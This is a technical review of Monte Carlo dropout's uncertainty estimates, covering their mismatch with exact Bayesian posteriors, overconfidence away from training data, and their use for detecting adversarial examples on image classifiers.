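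The variance of an average of 3,200 independent numbers is the variance of the individual numbers divided by 3,200, which is about 0.0003 for the cleaner set and 0.03 for the noisier one. At the lower dropout rate, the dropout variance was roughly 190 times too large in one case and 2.4 times too large in the other, so no single correction factor would fix both.

Because of the factor ȳ², larger predictions come with larger uncertainty. Suppose an engineer trains this network to predict a room temperature of 20 degrees Celsius, then retrains it on the same measurements in kelvin, where the answer is 293. The standard deviation rises almost fifteenfold, although the model has learned the same thing.

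The network in that example has no bias. Verdoja and Kyrki tested the effect of a bias in a small non-linear network trained on 32,000 noisy samples of a constant function. With a bias in the last layer, training drove the weights to zero and the bias to the constant. Dropout does not act on biases, so the variance vanished. Without the bias, the same data produced a steady, non-zero variance that depended on the dropout rate. On noise-free curves, also without the bias, the spread rose and fell with the height of the curve. Verdoja and Kyrki suggest using dropout only in the inner layers when outputs vary widely, because later non-linear layers can weaken this effect. All of these networks had one input and one output, so the results do not show how large the effect is in a large image classifier.

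Defenders can fairly answer that every Bayesian estimate depends on the prior and on choices about the network, such as whether to use ReLU or tanh units. *Deep Insights* treats the settings as adjustable: lower dropout rates reduce the uncertainty, short prior length-scales increase it, and larger models need higher dropout rates. But a fixed dropout rate has as much influence after a million examples as after ten, whereas the prior's influence on the exact posterior in the linear examples fades as data accumulate.

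### A finite set of models

If a model has two weights, both fitted to 2, dropout can produce four models: (2, 2), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0). With a keep probability of 0.8, their probabilities are 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04.

Dropout training without weight decay produces these weights if every training input is (1, 1) and the labels average 3.6. Such data constrain the sum of the two weights but not their difference. With unit noise and a unit prior, the exact variance after 100 examples is about 0.01 for the input (1, 1), whose prediction depends on the sum, and 2 for the input (1, −1), whose prediction depends on the difference. The dropout variance is 1.28 for both. Because the masks act on the weights independently, dropout cannot represent that one weight must be larger if the other is smaller.

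Le Folgoc and colleagues examined a slightly larger case. They built a curve from ten evenly spaced bumps of random height and fitted a model of the same form to noisy points on the curve, so the model had the right structure and only ten weights to learn. Dropout produced 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible curves, and none of them was the true one. The KL divergence from the exact posterior to the dropout distribution was infinite, while for five Gaussian approximations it ranged from 0.84 to 4.25.

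The infinite value is weaker evidence than it looks, because any finite set of points, even a million perfect samples from a continuous posterior, has an infinite divergence from that posterior when measured in this direction. The placement of the points is a more serious problem. Perfect samples would lie close together where the data determine the weights and spread out where they do not. The dropout points instead lie at the fitted weights and at copies with some of those weights set to zero, which Le Folgoc and colleagues call a design artefact. This arrangement produces several separate clusters of models even if the true posterior has a single peak.

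They conclude that dropout uses a different model from the one the modeller specified. In their reading, each weight has a switch, which is on with prior probability p. This is a sparsity prior, under which many weights are likely to be exactly zero. Full Bayesian inference on the changed model would use the data to update beliefs about both the weights and the switches. Monte Carlo dropout instead uses a single best estimate for the weights and keeps drawing the switches from their prior, so all the disagreement between passes comes from switches whose probabilities the data never updated.

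*Deep Insights* reaches a similar model from the defenders' side. It considers a spike-and-slab prior, which puts some probability on a weight of exactly zero and spreads the rest over other values. The best approximate posterior under that prior has a structure close to dropout's, and the chapter takes this as a sign that the structure is sensible. On both readings, dropout fits naturally with a belief in sparse weights. For someone who holds that belief, this supports the shape of dropout's distribution but not a fixed keep probability, which ought to change with evidence about which weights matter.

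### Repairing the KL term

The finite set of points also leaves the KL term in the derivation undefined. Gal and Ghahramani addressed this by blurring each point slightly. Another remedy, from Gal's thesis, is to restrict both the prior and q to a fine grid of values.

Hron and colleagues proved that the two remedies lead to the same objective. They subtract the constant that grows without limit as the blur shrinks or the grid becomes finer, which leaves a finite limit, the quasi-KL divergence:

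QKL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(ω) log [ q(ω) / p(ω) ]

The sum runs over the points of q, where q(ω) is a probability and p(ω) is the posterior density. Under this formula, q scores better when its points lie where the density is high and its probability is divided among them in proportion to the density. The posterior density at other points does not affect the score.

The repair does not change the trained network, because the quasi-KL divergence has the same gradients with respect to the weights as Gal and Ghahramani's loss. But it does change the interpretation, because the quasi-KL divergence, unlike an ordinary KL divergence, can be negative, and the objective built on it is no longer a lower bound on the log evidence. Using that objective to choose the prior length-scale might favor the prior that best suits dropout, even if it suits the data poorly. Hron and colleagues suggest that this is why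 people usually have to search for such settings by measuring error on held-out data.

They also give a case where the repaired objective works well. When they approximated a Gaussian cloud with a distribution confined to a line, the best line ran along the cloud's longest direction. They leave open whether the objective gives a sensible approximation to a neural network's posterior. Their criticism removes a theoretical guarantee but does not show that the uncertainty estimates are wrong, so it is less damaging to the method than the one-weight example.

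### Many masks, one explanation of the data

Variational inference tends to fit one peak of the posterior and miss the others. Using many dropout masks does not prevent this, because every masked network comes from the same set of fitted weights. Suppose a posterior over two weights has peaks at (2, 1) and (−1, 3). If training settles on the first peak, dropout also produces (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), none of which is near the second peak.

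Missing a peak of the posterior matters because different peaks can correspond to different explanations of the same data, and disagreement between those explanations should alert a user to an unfamiliar input. Dropout passes all use the same trained network with different units switched off, so they are variations of one explanation. If that explanation is wrong about some region of the input space, the passes may well be wrong in the same way.

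Grogan, Dutta and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument in *Quantifying Model Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*. They expect dropout to describe a single peak because its passes share most of their weights, although passes through a large network with a high dropout rate might have little in common. They trained a network of fewer than 1,000 parameters to reproduce three coefficients from a model of turbulent flow, using 80,000 noise-free examples. Because they knew the true function, they could compare each uncertainty estimate with the error at 490,000 test points.

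The spread of the dropout passes was much larger than their errors, although a method that covers only one peak would normally be overconfident. The one-weight network shows how this can happen. At a fixed dropout rate, training cannot remove the probability that dropout gives to a weight of zero, even after the data have ruled that value out. Dropout can therefore add variation that isn't in the posterior, even when it misses some of the posterior's own variation. Grogan and colleagues warn that an engineer might throw away accurate predictions because of this extra spread. They also doubt that the finding extends to all problems, and expect less variance in networks with many more parameters than training examples.

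In the same study, a set of 40 separately trained networks had the opposite problem. In one region its error was about 0.018, but its standard deviation was only 0.006, so disagreement between independently trained networks can also be an inaccurate measure of uncertainty.

### Adjusting the rate, or using only the order

Engineers can adjust the dropout rate, though much of the case against dropout assumes it is fixed. The usual approach is to try several rates and keep the one that gives the highest probability to held-out data. This can correct the overall scale of the uncertainty on familiar inputs, but it requires training the network several times. *Concrete Dropout* describes a way to learn the rate during training, which allows the uncertainty to change as more data arrive.

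*Deep Insights* proves that an optimised rate answers Osband's objection in linear regression. As the amount of data grows without limit, the best keep probability approaches 1, and the approximate posterior shrinks to a single point, as it should. The proof concerns the limit, however, and says nothing about the speed. In the one-weight network, the chapter's objective gives a best keep probability of

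p = 1 / (1 + exp(−2N²/(N + 1)))

After one example this is 0.73, and the dropout variance is 0.20 when the exact variance is 0.5. After ten examples, the chance of dropping the weight is about one in 80 million, and the dropout variance has fallen to 0.00000004, while the exact variance is still 0.09. A fixed rate left the model far too uncertain, but the optimised rate makes its variance about two million times too small. Neither rate fits because dropout can represent a weight that is either 2 or 0, but not one that is somewhere around 2. Osband and colleagues say that learned rates in general improve the approximation in the limit, but with no guarantee about how quickly or how closely it approaches exact inference.

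Results in larger networks were mixed. Gal and Mark van der Wilk trained networks with four hidden layers of 1,024 units at a range of dropout rates. When they set the model precision τ to 20 or 50, rates with a higher evidence lower bound also gave higher probability to test data. With τ at 10, a dropout rate of 0.5 had a higher bound than no dropout but did worse on the test data. With a thousand times more training data, the bound and test performance agreed again, which suggests that the prior had dominated the objective. *Deep Insights* also considers whether the dropout rate is part of the model rather than the approximation. If so, changing the rate would change the evidence itself, and a higher bound would no longer imply a closer approximation. Le Folgoc and colleagues later based their criticism on a similar interpretation.

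Another defence of Monte Carlo dropout is that its uncertainty estimates can be useful even if their scale is wrong. A system that sends its least certain predictions to a human only needs to rank them correctly, and multiplying every variance by 60 would not change the ranking. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey of safety methods for neural networks, reports that researchers commonly judge dropout uncertainty by how well it correlates with the model's errors. The survey also calls the method a rudimentary approximation to the true posterior that risks overconfident false predictions, but an estimate can be poor as Bayesian inference and still rank predictions well.

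There is a plausible reason to expect disagreement between dropout passes to measure ignorance. Dropout measures how much a prediction depends on particular units. Suppose a classifier's logit for the label 1 exceeds its logit for the label 7 by 0.3, and some of its units each contribute 0.5 to that margin. Removing any one of those units changes the label, so the passes disagree. With a margin of 5, the passes would all agree. On ordinary data, narrow margins often belong to ambiguous or badly written digits, which the network is also most likely to get wrong.

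The same reasoning shows when the uncertainty ranking will fail. An unfamiliar input may activate many units that all favour one class, so that removing a few of them does not change the prediction. The passes then agree on a label that the training data do not support, and the input ranks among the most certain.

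## Confident predictions far from the training data

Dropout gave zero variance to an unseen input in the two-weight example, but that example is an extreme case. To see how dropout behaves in ordinary networks, researchers leave a region out of the training data and compare dropout's uncertainty there with that of a more accurate method. On small problems, they can compare it with a Gaussian process, whose posterior can be calculated exactly in regression, or with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which samples a network's possible weights by following the gradient of the posterior. With enough samples, HMC reproduces the true posterior, but it is far too slow for large networks.

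### A gap in the training data

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, trained a dropout network on noisy points from a wavy curve. The points lay between −1.3 and 1.3, with none between −0.5 and 0.5. The network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units and a dropout rate of 0.15. For comparison, they fitted a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network, sampled with a variant of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, to the same data. They repeated the test with 15, 50 and 150 training points.

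The Gaussian process and the Bayesian network both gave narrow 95% intervals near the training points and wider ones in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. Dropout's interval had nearly the same width everywhere, regardless of the number of training points. In some places it was narrower where data were missing than where they were plentiful. Increasing the noise from a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.2 widened dropout's interval across the whole range, but still no more in the gap than elsewhere. Four random initialisations produced different average curves, but the interval's width stayed nearly constant in each.

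The second experiment used a two-dimensional surface with rapid ripples inside a central circle, and all the training points came from outside that circle. The Gaussian process was trained on 500 points and the dropout network on 10,000, because those numbers gave the two models a similar fit in the training region. The Gaussian process had low variance around the data and high variance inside the circle. Dropout had the same variance throughout, and its predictions inside the circle were badly wrong. No method could have predicted ripples that were absent from its training data, so the errors are not a fault of dropout, but its constant variance did not indicate that its predictions were less reliable there.

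Djupskås and colleagues limit their conclusion to dropout as they implemented it, and say that rejecting the method altogether would take further experiments. The models also differed in ways that affect uncertainty. The Bayesian network used tanh units, while the dropout network used ReLU units. The Gaussian process used a covariance function under which the values at two distant points are almost unrelated, so its uncertainty had to rise away from the data. The width of the reference intervals therefore depends on assumptions that the dropout network did not share. These differences are less likely to explain why the dropout network's uncertainty did not respond to the gap, since both reference models responded to it despite being quite different from each other. Results for dropout networks vary more outside the range of the data. In Gal and Ghahramani's carbon dioxide experiment, a ReLU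 network's uncertainty did grow with distance.

### Why one hidden layer cannot be uncertain in a gap

For some networks, Monte Carlo dropout cannot produce extra uncertainty between two groups of training points. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved this in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* for fully connected networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, when dropout acts on the hidden units but not on the inputs. The variance of such a network's output is a convex function of the input, so its graph along the line between two points never rises above the straight line joining its values at the ends. The variance anywhere between two groups of data therefore cannot exceed the larger of the variances at the two ends.

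The proof is short. On each pass, the output of the network is

f(x) = Σᵢ zᵢ wᵢ g(aᵢ(x)) + b

where zᵢ is the mask entry for hidden unit i, wᵢ is its outgoing weight, g is the ReLU function and aᵢ(x) is the unit's input, which is a linear function of x. Only the mask entries are random, and they are independent, so their variances add up. With p as the keep probability,

Var f(x) = p(1 − p) Σᵢ wᵢ² g(aᵢ(x))²

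The squared ReLU of an input a is zero when a is negative and a² when a is positive, which makes it convex. It stays convex when a is a linear function of x, and a sum of convex functions is convex.

To be uncertain only in the gap, the network would need units that are active there and inactive at the data on both sides. A ReLU unit cannot do this, because if it is active in the gap, its output stays the same or grows in at least one direction. It therefore contributes at least as much variance at one of the two groups of data. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at x = −1 and at x = 1, it is at most 0.1 everywhere between them, whatever the weights and the keep probability, so a better optimiser or a different prior cannot raise it above that limit. The theorem does allow the variance to grow beyond the outermost data.

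Applying dropout to the inputs as well means the variance no longer has to be convex, but the variance at the origin still cannot exceed the largest variance at any set of points that surrounds it. Engineers often shift their data to have a mean of zero, so the origin is often in the middle of the training inputs.

A convex variance isn't always a mistake, since exact Bayesian inference in linear regression also produces one. Foong and colleagues therefore checked what accurate inference would give for the same kind of network. They trained networks with 50 hidden units on two clusters of points in a plane, centred on (−1, −1) and (1, 1). They used two references: HMC with 250,000 samples, and the Gaussian process that the network approaches as its hidden layer widens to infinity. The two references agreed almost perfectly, and both gave much higher uncertainty between the clusters than at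 them. Dropout gave the same low uncertainty between the clusters as at them, so the overconfidence comes from the dropout approximation rather than the model.

### What deeper networks could do, and what they learn

The restriction does not apply to networks with two or more hidden layers. Foong and colleagues proved that such a network, with enough units and no dropout on its inputs, can match any continuous average prediction and any continuous variance as closely as required over a bounded region.

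The construction uses pairs of units in the second hidden layer. The units in a pair have the same incoming weights, so they output the same value h(x), but their outgoing weights are 1 and −1. With a keep probability of 0.5, dropout keeps both units or drops both in half of the passes, and the pair contributes nothing. In the other half it keeps only one, and the pair contributes either h(x) or −h(x). The average contribution is zero and the variance is h(x)²/2. The first hidden layer lets h take almost any shape, including a bump that is high in a gap in the data and close to zero at the data points. A separate group of many units with small outgoing weights produces the average prediction and adds very little variance.

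Dropout on the inputs breaks this construction at any depth. If a network has one input and a dropout rate of 0.05, its input is set to zero on 5% of passes, and on those passes its output does not depend on x. Its uncertainty therefore cannot be low at two inputs where its average predictions are very different. If the standard deviation is below 0.1 at both, the averages cannot differ by more than about 1.3.

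The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. To test this, Foong and colleagues trained networks with one to ten hidden layers on the two clusters, at a dropout rate of 0.05. They compared dropout's standard deviation with that of the infinitely wide reference at 300 points along the line through both clusters. Dropout's standard deviation was often about ten times too small between the clusters and somewhat too large at them. Adding layers did not help. A prior with smaller weights reduced the overconfidence between the clusters but made dropout even more underconfident at the data.

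They also trained a network with two hidden layers to reproduce the reference's average and variance directly, then gradually replaced that goal with the ordinary dropout loss. By the end, the extra uncertainty in the gap had disappeared. The network had started close to a good answer and moved away from it, so the dropout loss must be at least partly responsible for the lost uncertainty.

This result is more relevant to the experiments of Djupskås and colleagues than the theorem is. The theorem does not apply to their dropout networks, which had two hidden layers, and in principle a wide enough network of that kind could have been uncertain in the gap. The theorem also does not cover the flat intervals they found outside the data.

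The missing uncertainty can cause practical problems. Foong and colleagues tested active learning, in which a program asks for labels on the examples it is least certain about. They used 11,934 records about ship propulsion, each with 14 input values. They started with five labelled records and added 50 more, choosing either the most uncertain ones or random ones. The table gives the average prediction error (root mean squared error) on held-out records. A model that always predicts the mean would score about 1.

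| Hidden layers | Dropout, most uncertain | Dropout, random | Gaussian process, most uncertain | Gaussian process, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

Choosing records by uncertainty cut the Gaussian process's error by about two thirds. With dropout, it tripled the error of the shallowest network and made little difference to the others. The shallowest network kept selecting records close to ones it already had, because its uncertainty there did not fall as it received labels. The one-weight network in the previous section behaved the same way. However, Foong and colleagues picked this dataset because they had already seen active learning fail on it, so the result illustrates a possible failure rather than typical performance.

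### Classifiers outside their training data

In classification, the softmax creates a further problem. Liu, Pagliardini and colleagues (2021), in *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, trained a dropout network to separate two clusters of points in a plane, centred near (−2, −2) and (2, 2). Measured by predictive entropy over 100 passes, the network was uncertain only near the class boundary and confident about many points far from both clusters. Larger networks, with up to 10,000 units or four hidden layers, showed the same pattern, as did networks with other dropout rates. A Gaussian process, by contrast, was uncertain everywhere far from the data.

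They then trained on images of the digits 0 and 1 from MNIST. For a random pair of images x⁰ and x¹, they computed

x = t · x¹ + (1 − t) · x⁰

for values of t from −1 to 2. Values between 0 and 1 blend the two digits. At t = 2, the formula doubles the brightness of the 1 and subtracts the 0, which gives some pixels values that no real image has. Dropout was uncertain about an even blend but confident about images outside the range from 0 to 1. The Gaussian process, which worked on 20 features extracted by a separate network, was uncertain about both.

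A Bayesian network sampled with HMC was also confident outside the range. The softmax may explain this. Suppose that on three passes the logit for the label 1 leads the logit for the label 0 by 2, 3 and 4, giving the label 1 probabilities of 0.88, 0.95 and 0.98. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every pixel doubles the logits, so the leads become 4, 6 and 8 and the probabilities become 0.98, 0.998 and 0.9997. The image is now less like the training data, but the passes agree more closely. In regression, the wider spread of the outputs would count as greater uncertainty, but here the softmax squeezes the probabilities together near 1. The same happens with weights drawn from the exact posterior if the draws already favour the same label, so this failure is probably not due to dropout's approximation alone.

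Liu and colleagues accept that the extrapolated images may make no sense in the real world. Dropout did better on more natural unfamiliar images. The same kind of network had an average entropy between 0.33 and 0.50 on the digits 2 to 9, compared with 0.04 on zeros and 0.02 on ones. An engineer could easily set a threshold between these averages, although individual digits would vary around them.

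Their last test used ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier, with a dropout rate of 0.2 after each convolutional layer. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and showed it pictures from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes. Dropout produced fewer confident predictions than a single ordinary pass, but many remained, some with probabilities above 0.9. Some of these mistakes are more understandable than others. For instance, CIFAR-100 contains pickup trucks, and a network that has learned to recognise lorries has some reason to call them trucks.

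### Holes in a map of digit images

These experiments test inputs that someone chose in advance. Smith and Gal mapped a digit classifier's uncertainty to get a broader view of where it is confident. They used a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress images and restore them. The encoder reduced each MNIST digit to two numbers, its position on the map. The decoder could turn any position into an image, including positions where no training digit lay. For each point on the map, they decoded an image, ran it through the dropout classifier many times and recorded the mutual information.

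The map looked reasonable near the training digits. Mutual information was low both within clusters and between neighbouring ones. Between clusters, the decoder produced shapes that could be either of two digits, and predictive entropy was high, as it should be for ambiguous images. Further out, Smith and Gal found "holes", regions where the network was confident although the decoded images were nonsense. One shapeless image received the label 2 with high confidence. In other large regions far from any digit, predictive entropy was high but mutual information was low, because the dropout passes all gave similar, uncertain predictions when their predictions should have differed.

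Dropout's uncertainty did rise for some unfamiliar images. Smith and Gal blended pairs of digits either by averaging their pixels, which gives a faint overlay that looks like neither digit, or by decoding a point halfway between them on the map, which gives a plausible but ambiguous digit. Mutual information rose sharply for the overlays but stayed roughly level for the ambiguous digits, and 3,000 random pairs showed the same difference. Predictive entropy rose in both cases.

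The holes could exist because the true posterior is confident there too, or because dropout lost uncertainty that the posterior has. Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, tested this by drawing the same map with HMC. The HMC map did not have the holes, so the dropout approximation caused them on this map. Across a grid of points, the two methods' mutual information was correlated, but dropout's was zero at some points where HMC's was not.

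They had also checked that HMC was a sensible reference. They generated 5,000 artificial digits from a map on which they had defined the data density themselves, so they knew how probable each image was. The mutual information from HMC rose as the density fell, as a measure of unfamiliarity should.

This does not necessarily contradict Liu and colleagues' finding that their HMC network was confident about extrapolated digits. The two teams tested different images, and an accurate posterior need not be uncertain about every strange input. HMC shows how much uncertainty the network and its prior imply, but that may not be enough to be useful.

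The map also covers very little of the space of possible images, because the decoder can only produce images that two numbers can describe. The holes prove that the network confidently classifies some nonsense images, but they don't show how common such images are, and Gal and Smith describe the three they print as cherry-picked. Smith and Gal suggest that dropout has these holes because it captures only one peak of the posterior. An ensemble of several separately trained dropout networks had fewer holes, which supports this explanation. A few holes may be enough for an attacker, and Gal and Smith turned the search for them into an attack.

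### Larger networks and shifted data

Dropout does better in experiments with larger image classifiers, though it is seldom the best method. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, a 2026 comparison of alternatives to ensembles that need less computation, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested it on heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs and on pictures of house numbers. Dropout improved on a single ordinary network, but deep ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, were the most accurate and best calibrated. Given a random house number and a random CIFAR-10 photograph, dropout assigned higher uncertainty to the house number about 88% of the time.

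A score like this averages over every possible threshold, including ones that would raise far too many false alarms in practice. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Epistemic Uncertainty Adversarial Training*, Everett, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) allowed a detector to reject at most 1% of ordinary images. They used ensembles of five dropout networks, which should be more reliable than one, and measured uncertainty by mutual information. At that limit, the ensembles often failed to flag images from clearly different datasets, and even images of pure random noise, which should be the easiest to flag because they resemble no class.

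In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) cite a 2019 finding by Ovadia and colleagues that deep ensembles kept their advantage over other methods as test data moved further from the training data. But they warn against applying such rankings to small datasets. They trained six methods on 50 random samples of each size and calculated the probability that dropout truly had the better average score. On a dataset about the energy efficiency of buildings, it was almost 1 with 50 training examples and 0.019 with 200. The test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, so these reversals concern familiar inputs, but they are still a reason not to rank methods by a few small experiments.

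The design of the network can matter more than the choice between similar sampling methods. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) compared dropout with a method that randomly skips whole layers, using networks that find and label objects in photographs. The test images came from COCO-O, six collections of images that differ from ordinary photographs, including one of tattoos. The two sampling methods performed similarly, but results varied between networks. On the tattoos, Faster R-CNN's precision fell by about 76%, and its average entropy nearly doubled, from 0.80 to 1.57. The precision of RT-DETRx, a newer design, fell by 69%, but its entropy hardly changed. An entropy threshold that gave useful warnings for Faster R-CNN could therefore miss most of RT-DETRx's failures.

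## Detecting adversarial examples from dropout uncertainty

Dropout uncertainty can help detect attacks even if it misses some unfamiliar inputs, provided that attacked images tend to have higher uncertainty than ordinary ones. Several groups reported in 2017 and 2018 that they do. Most of this evidence came from small images, and the attackers did not try to keep the uncertainty low. A test on large photographs gave a weaker result, which disappeared when other researchers corrected errors in the code.

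### Rejecting inputs above a threshold

The detector combines the outputs of repeated dropout passes into one uncertainty score, such as mutual information or softmax variance. It rejects the input if the score is above a threshold, and otherwise returns the label with the highest average probability.

The defender sets the threshold using clean images from outside the training set. To reject about 5% of ordinary inputs, the defender can score 1,000 of these images and set the threshold just below the 50th highest score. This requires no adversarial examples, so in principle the detector could also catch attacks not yet invented.

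The detector draws new dropout masks on each attempt, so it may reject an input near the threshold and then accept the same input the next time. An attacker who can resubmit inputs therefore has several chances.

False alarms are a bigger problem when attacks are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is adversarial, and the detector rejects 90% of adversarial inputs and 5% of ordinary ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, it rejects 90 adversarial ones and 4,995 ordinary ones, so fewer than 2% of the inputs it rejects are adversarial.

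### How researchers score detectors

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more ordinary inputs. To avoid depending on one threshold, researchers often report the AUC. This is the area under a curve that plots the share of attacks caught (the true-positive rate) against the share of ordinary inputs rejected (the false-positive rate) as the threshold changes.

The AUC equals the probability that a random adversarial input has a higher score than a random clean one. If two adversarial images score 0.3 and 0.6 and two clean images score 0.1 and 0.4, the adversarial image scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. An AUC below 0.5 means attacks tend to lower the score.

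A stricter measure is the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate, often 1% or 5%. If the scores for clean and adversarial inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.9 catches about 57% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%, but only about 30% at 1%.

In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) use average selective accuracy, which also accounts for the classifier's accuracy. They mix equal numbers of clean and attacked images, reject the most uncertain ones first, measure accuracy on the rest at every rejection rate from 0% to 99%, and take the mean of these accuracies.

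Suppose the classifier labels every clean image correctly and every attacked image wrongly. A perfect detector rejects all the attacked images first, so after it has rejected a fraction r of the whole set, the accuracy is

0.5 / (1 − r)

until it reaches 100% at r = 0.5. A detector that rejects at random stays at 50%. The worst possible detector rejects all the clean images first, and accuracy falls to zero at r = 0.5.

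Feng and colleagues give the best, random and worst average accuracies as 87.5%, 50% and 12.5%. For the best and worst cases, they treat the rise and fall in accuracy as straight lines. The exact curves average about 84.7% and 15.3%. Real results can exceed the best-case figure if some attacks fail, because the classifier still labels those images correctly.

### Rising uncertainty on attacked digits

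Li and Gal's early evidence came from networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 units, trained on MNIST. They attacked the test digits with single gradient steps of up to 0.5, with pixel values ranging from 0 to 1. An ordinary network gave confident wrong answers, but the dropout networks' predictive entropy, measured over ten passes, rose with step size.

Li and Gal also tried to make the networks label other digits as 0, using 40 steps of size 0.01. The dropout networks were still fairly uncertain after 40 steps. When they did become confident in the label 0, the altered images looked so much like zeros that a person would also call them zeros, so they hardly counted as adversarial examples.

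Predictive entropy also rises on ambiguous digits, such as an image partway between a 7 and a 0, so the increase doesn't establish that the attacked images lay far from the training data. Li and Gal set no threshold, measured no detection rate, and described the results as initial.

Later in 2017, Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae attacked four kinds of Bayesian network on MNIST, including one with dropout, in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*. Because these networks' predictions vary between passes, they adapted the fast gradient method by averaging the predictions of 100 passes before computing the gradient. Predictive entropy, mutual information and the variation ratio (the share of passes that disagree with the most common label) all rose with the perturbation budget. Uncertainty also rose on images they made by attacking a separate, ordinary network.

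Rawat and colleagues concluded that these measures could support a detector, but they did not build one, and some of their other results suggest it would have trouble. Random noise raised uncertainty much as attacks did, so a detector would also reject harmless noisy images. The dropout network also made confident predictions on artificial noise with the same average pixel values and correlations as real digits. Some of the attacks were also far from subtle, since the largest budget in their comparison with noise, 0.5, is enough to turn any image a uniform grey.

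Both studies relied heavily on the one-step attack, which often produces an image that the network is unsure how to classify. An attack with many steps can continue until the network is confident in the wrong label.

On three image datasets, the dropout networks that Feng and colleagues trained had an average selective accuracy between 75% and 83% against the fast gradient method, compared with the 50% that random rejection would give. PGD brought the same networks well below 50%.

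### A detector with two measurements

Feinman and colleagues built a detector and tested it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The detector combines dropout uncertainty with an estimate of how unusual the image is, so its results don't show how well dropout uncertainty alone detects adversarial examples.

For the dropout part, Feinman and colleagues used softmax variance over 50 passes, with a dropout rate of 0.5 in the later layers. The other part compares the image with training images that carry the label the network has just predicted. If φ(x) is the list of activations in the last hidden layer, the density estimate is

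K(x) = Σᵢ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

where the sum runs over those training images. It is high if many of them produce activations similar to those of x, and the constant σ sets how close two lists must be to count as similar. This calculation doesn't require dropout. A logistic regression, a simple classifier, then weighs the two measurements. Feinman and colleagues trained it on adversarial examples from the same attacks that they used in the test, so the detector had seen the kinds of attack it would face.

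The combined detector had an AUC of 0.926 on MNIST, 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on the house numbers. Feinman and colleagues plotted separate curves for uncertainty and density but did not give their AUCs. They reported how often each attack raised an image's uncertainty or lowered its density compared with the original, and the table gives these results for CIFAR-10. The basic iterative method is a close relative of PGD, and the saliency map attack changes a limited number of influential pixels.

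| Attack | Images with higher uncertainty | Images with lower density | AUC of combined detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient | 74.7% | 70.1% | 0.722 |
| Basic iterative, stopping once the label changes | 83.4% | 76.4% | 0.811 |
| Basic iterative, continuing well beyond that | 4.0% | 98.8% | 0.954 |
| Saliency map | 93.5% | 91.5% | 0.915 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 92.9% | 92.4% | 0.922 |

Uncertainty rose on most images when the iterative attack stopped as soon as the label changed, but on only 4% when it continued. The longer attack also moved the images further from the originals, with an average L2 distance of 2.14 instead of 0.48. The density estimate correctly scored nearly all of these images as more unusual than the originals, while the predictions from the dropout passes varied less. A rule that rejects uncertain images would have missed most of these attacks, so the AUC of 0.954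 must depend mainly on density.

The longer attack reduces the variance because it makes the network confident. A number between 0 and 1 with an average of m has a variance of at most m(1 − m). If the average probability of the wrong label is 0.5, its variance across passes can be as high as 0.25, but at an average of 0.99 the limit is 0.0099. An attacker who only wants a confident wrong answer therefore removes most of the disagreement that the detector needs, even without knowing that the detector exists.

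None of the attacks in this test took the detector into account, and Carlini and Wagner soon defeated it with attacks designed to evade it.

*APRICOT* (2019) applied the same two measurements to physical patches that cause Faster R-CNN to mislabel objects in photographs. It used dropout only near the end of the network, because using it earlier would have changed which regions the network processed. Uncertainty alone worked almost as well as uncertainty combined with density. Many patches caused errors without producing the label the attacker wanted, which suggests that these detections lay near a boundary between classes, where dropout passes give different predictions. Ordinary mistakes and unusual objects complicated the results.

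### Cats and dogs

Defences that work on MNIST often fail on more realistic images, so Smith and Gal tested dropout on photographs of cats and dogs. They took a ResNet pretrained to classify a large collection of photographs and replaced its last layer with a dropout layer and a new output layer. Only the new part used dropout, so all 20 passes received the same features from the earlier layers and could differ only in how they weighted them. If an attack changed a photograph of a cat so that nearly all its features resembled those of a dog, dropping some of them would make little difference.

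Smith and Gal used the fast gradient method, the basic iterative method and the momentum iterative method, which carries over part of each step's direction into the next. The budget ε was 5 or 10 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. The detector had to distinguish attacked photographs from a mixture of clean ones and ones with random noise. The table gives the AUC for each uncertainty measure, and the share of attacks that changed the label while dropout was on.

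| Attack | ε | Entropy, dropout off | Entropy, dropout on | Mutual information | Label changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient | 5 | 0.439 | 0.426 | 0.557 | 56% |
| Basic iterative | 5 | 0.322 | 0.071 | 0.728 | 90% |
| Momentum iterative | 5 | 0.347 | 0.048 | 0.657 | 92% |
| Fast gradient | 10 | 0.502 | 0.480 | 0.529 | 55% |
| Basic iterative | 10 | 0.302 | 0.069 | 0.708 | 92% |
| Momentum iterative | 10 | 0.350 | 0.053 | 0.661 | 91% |

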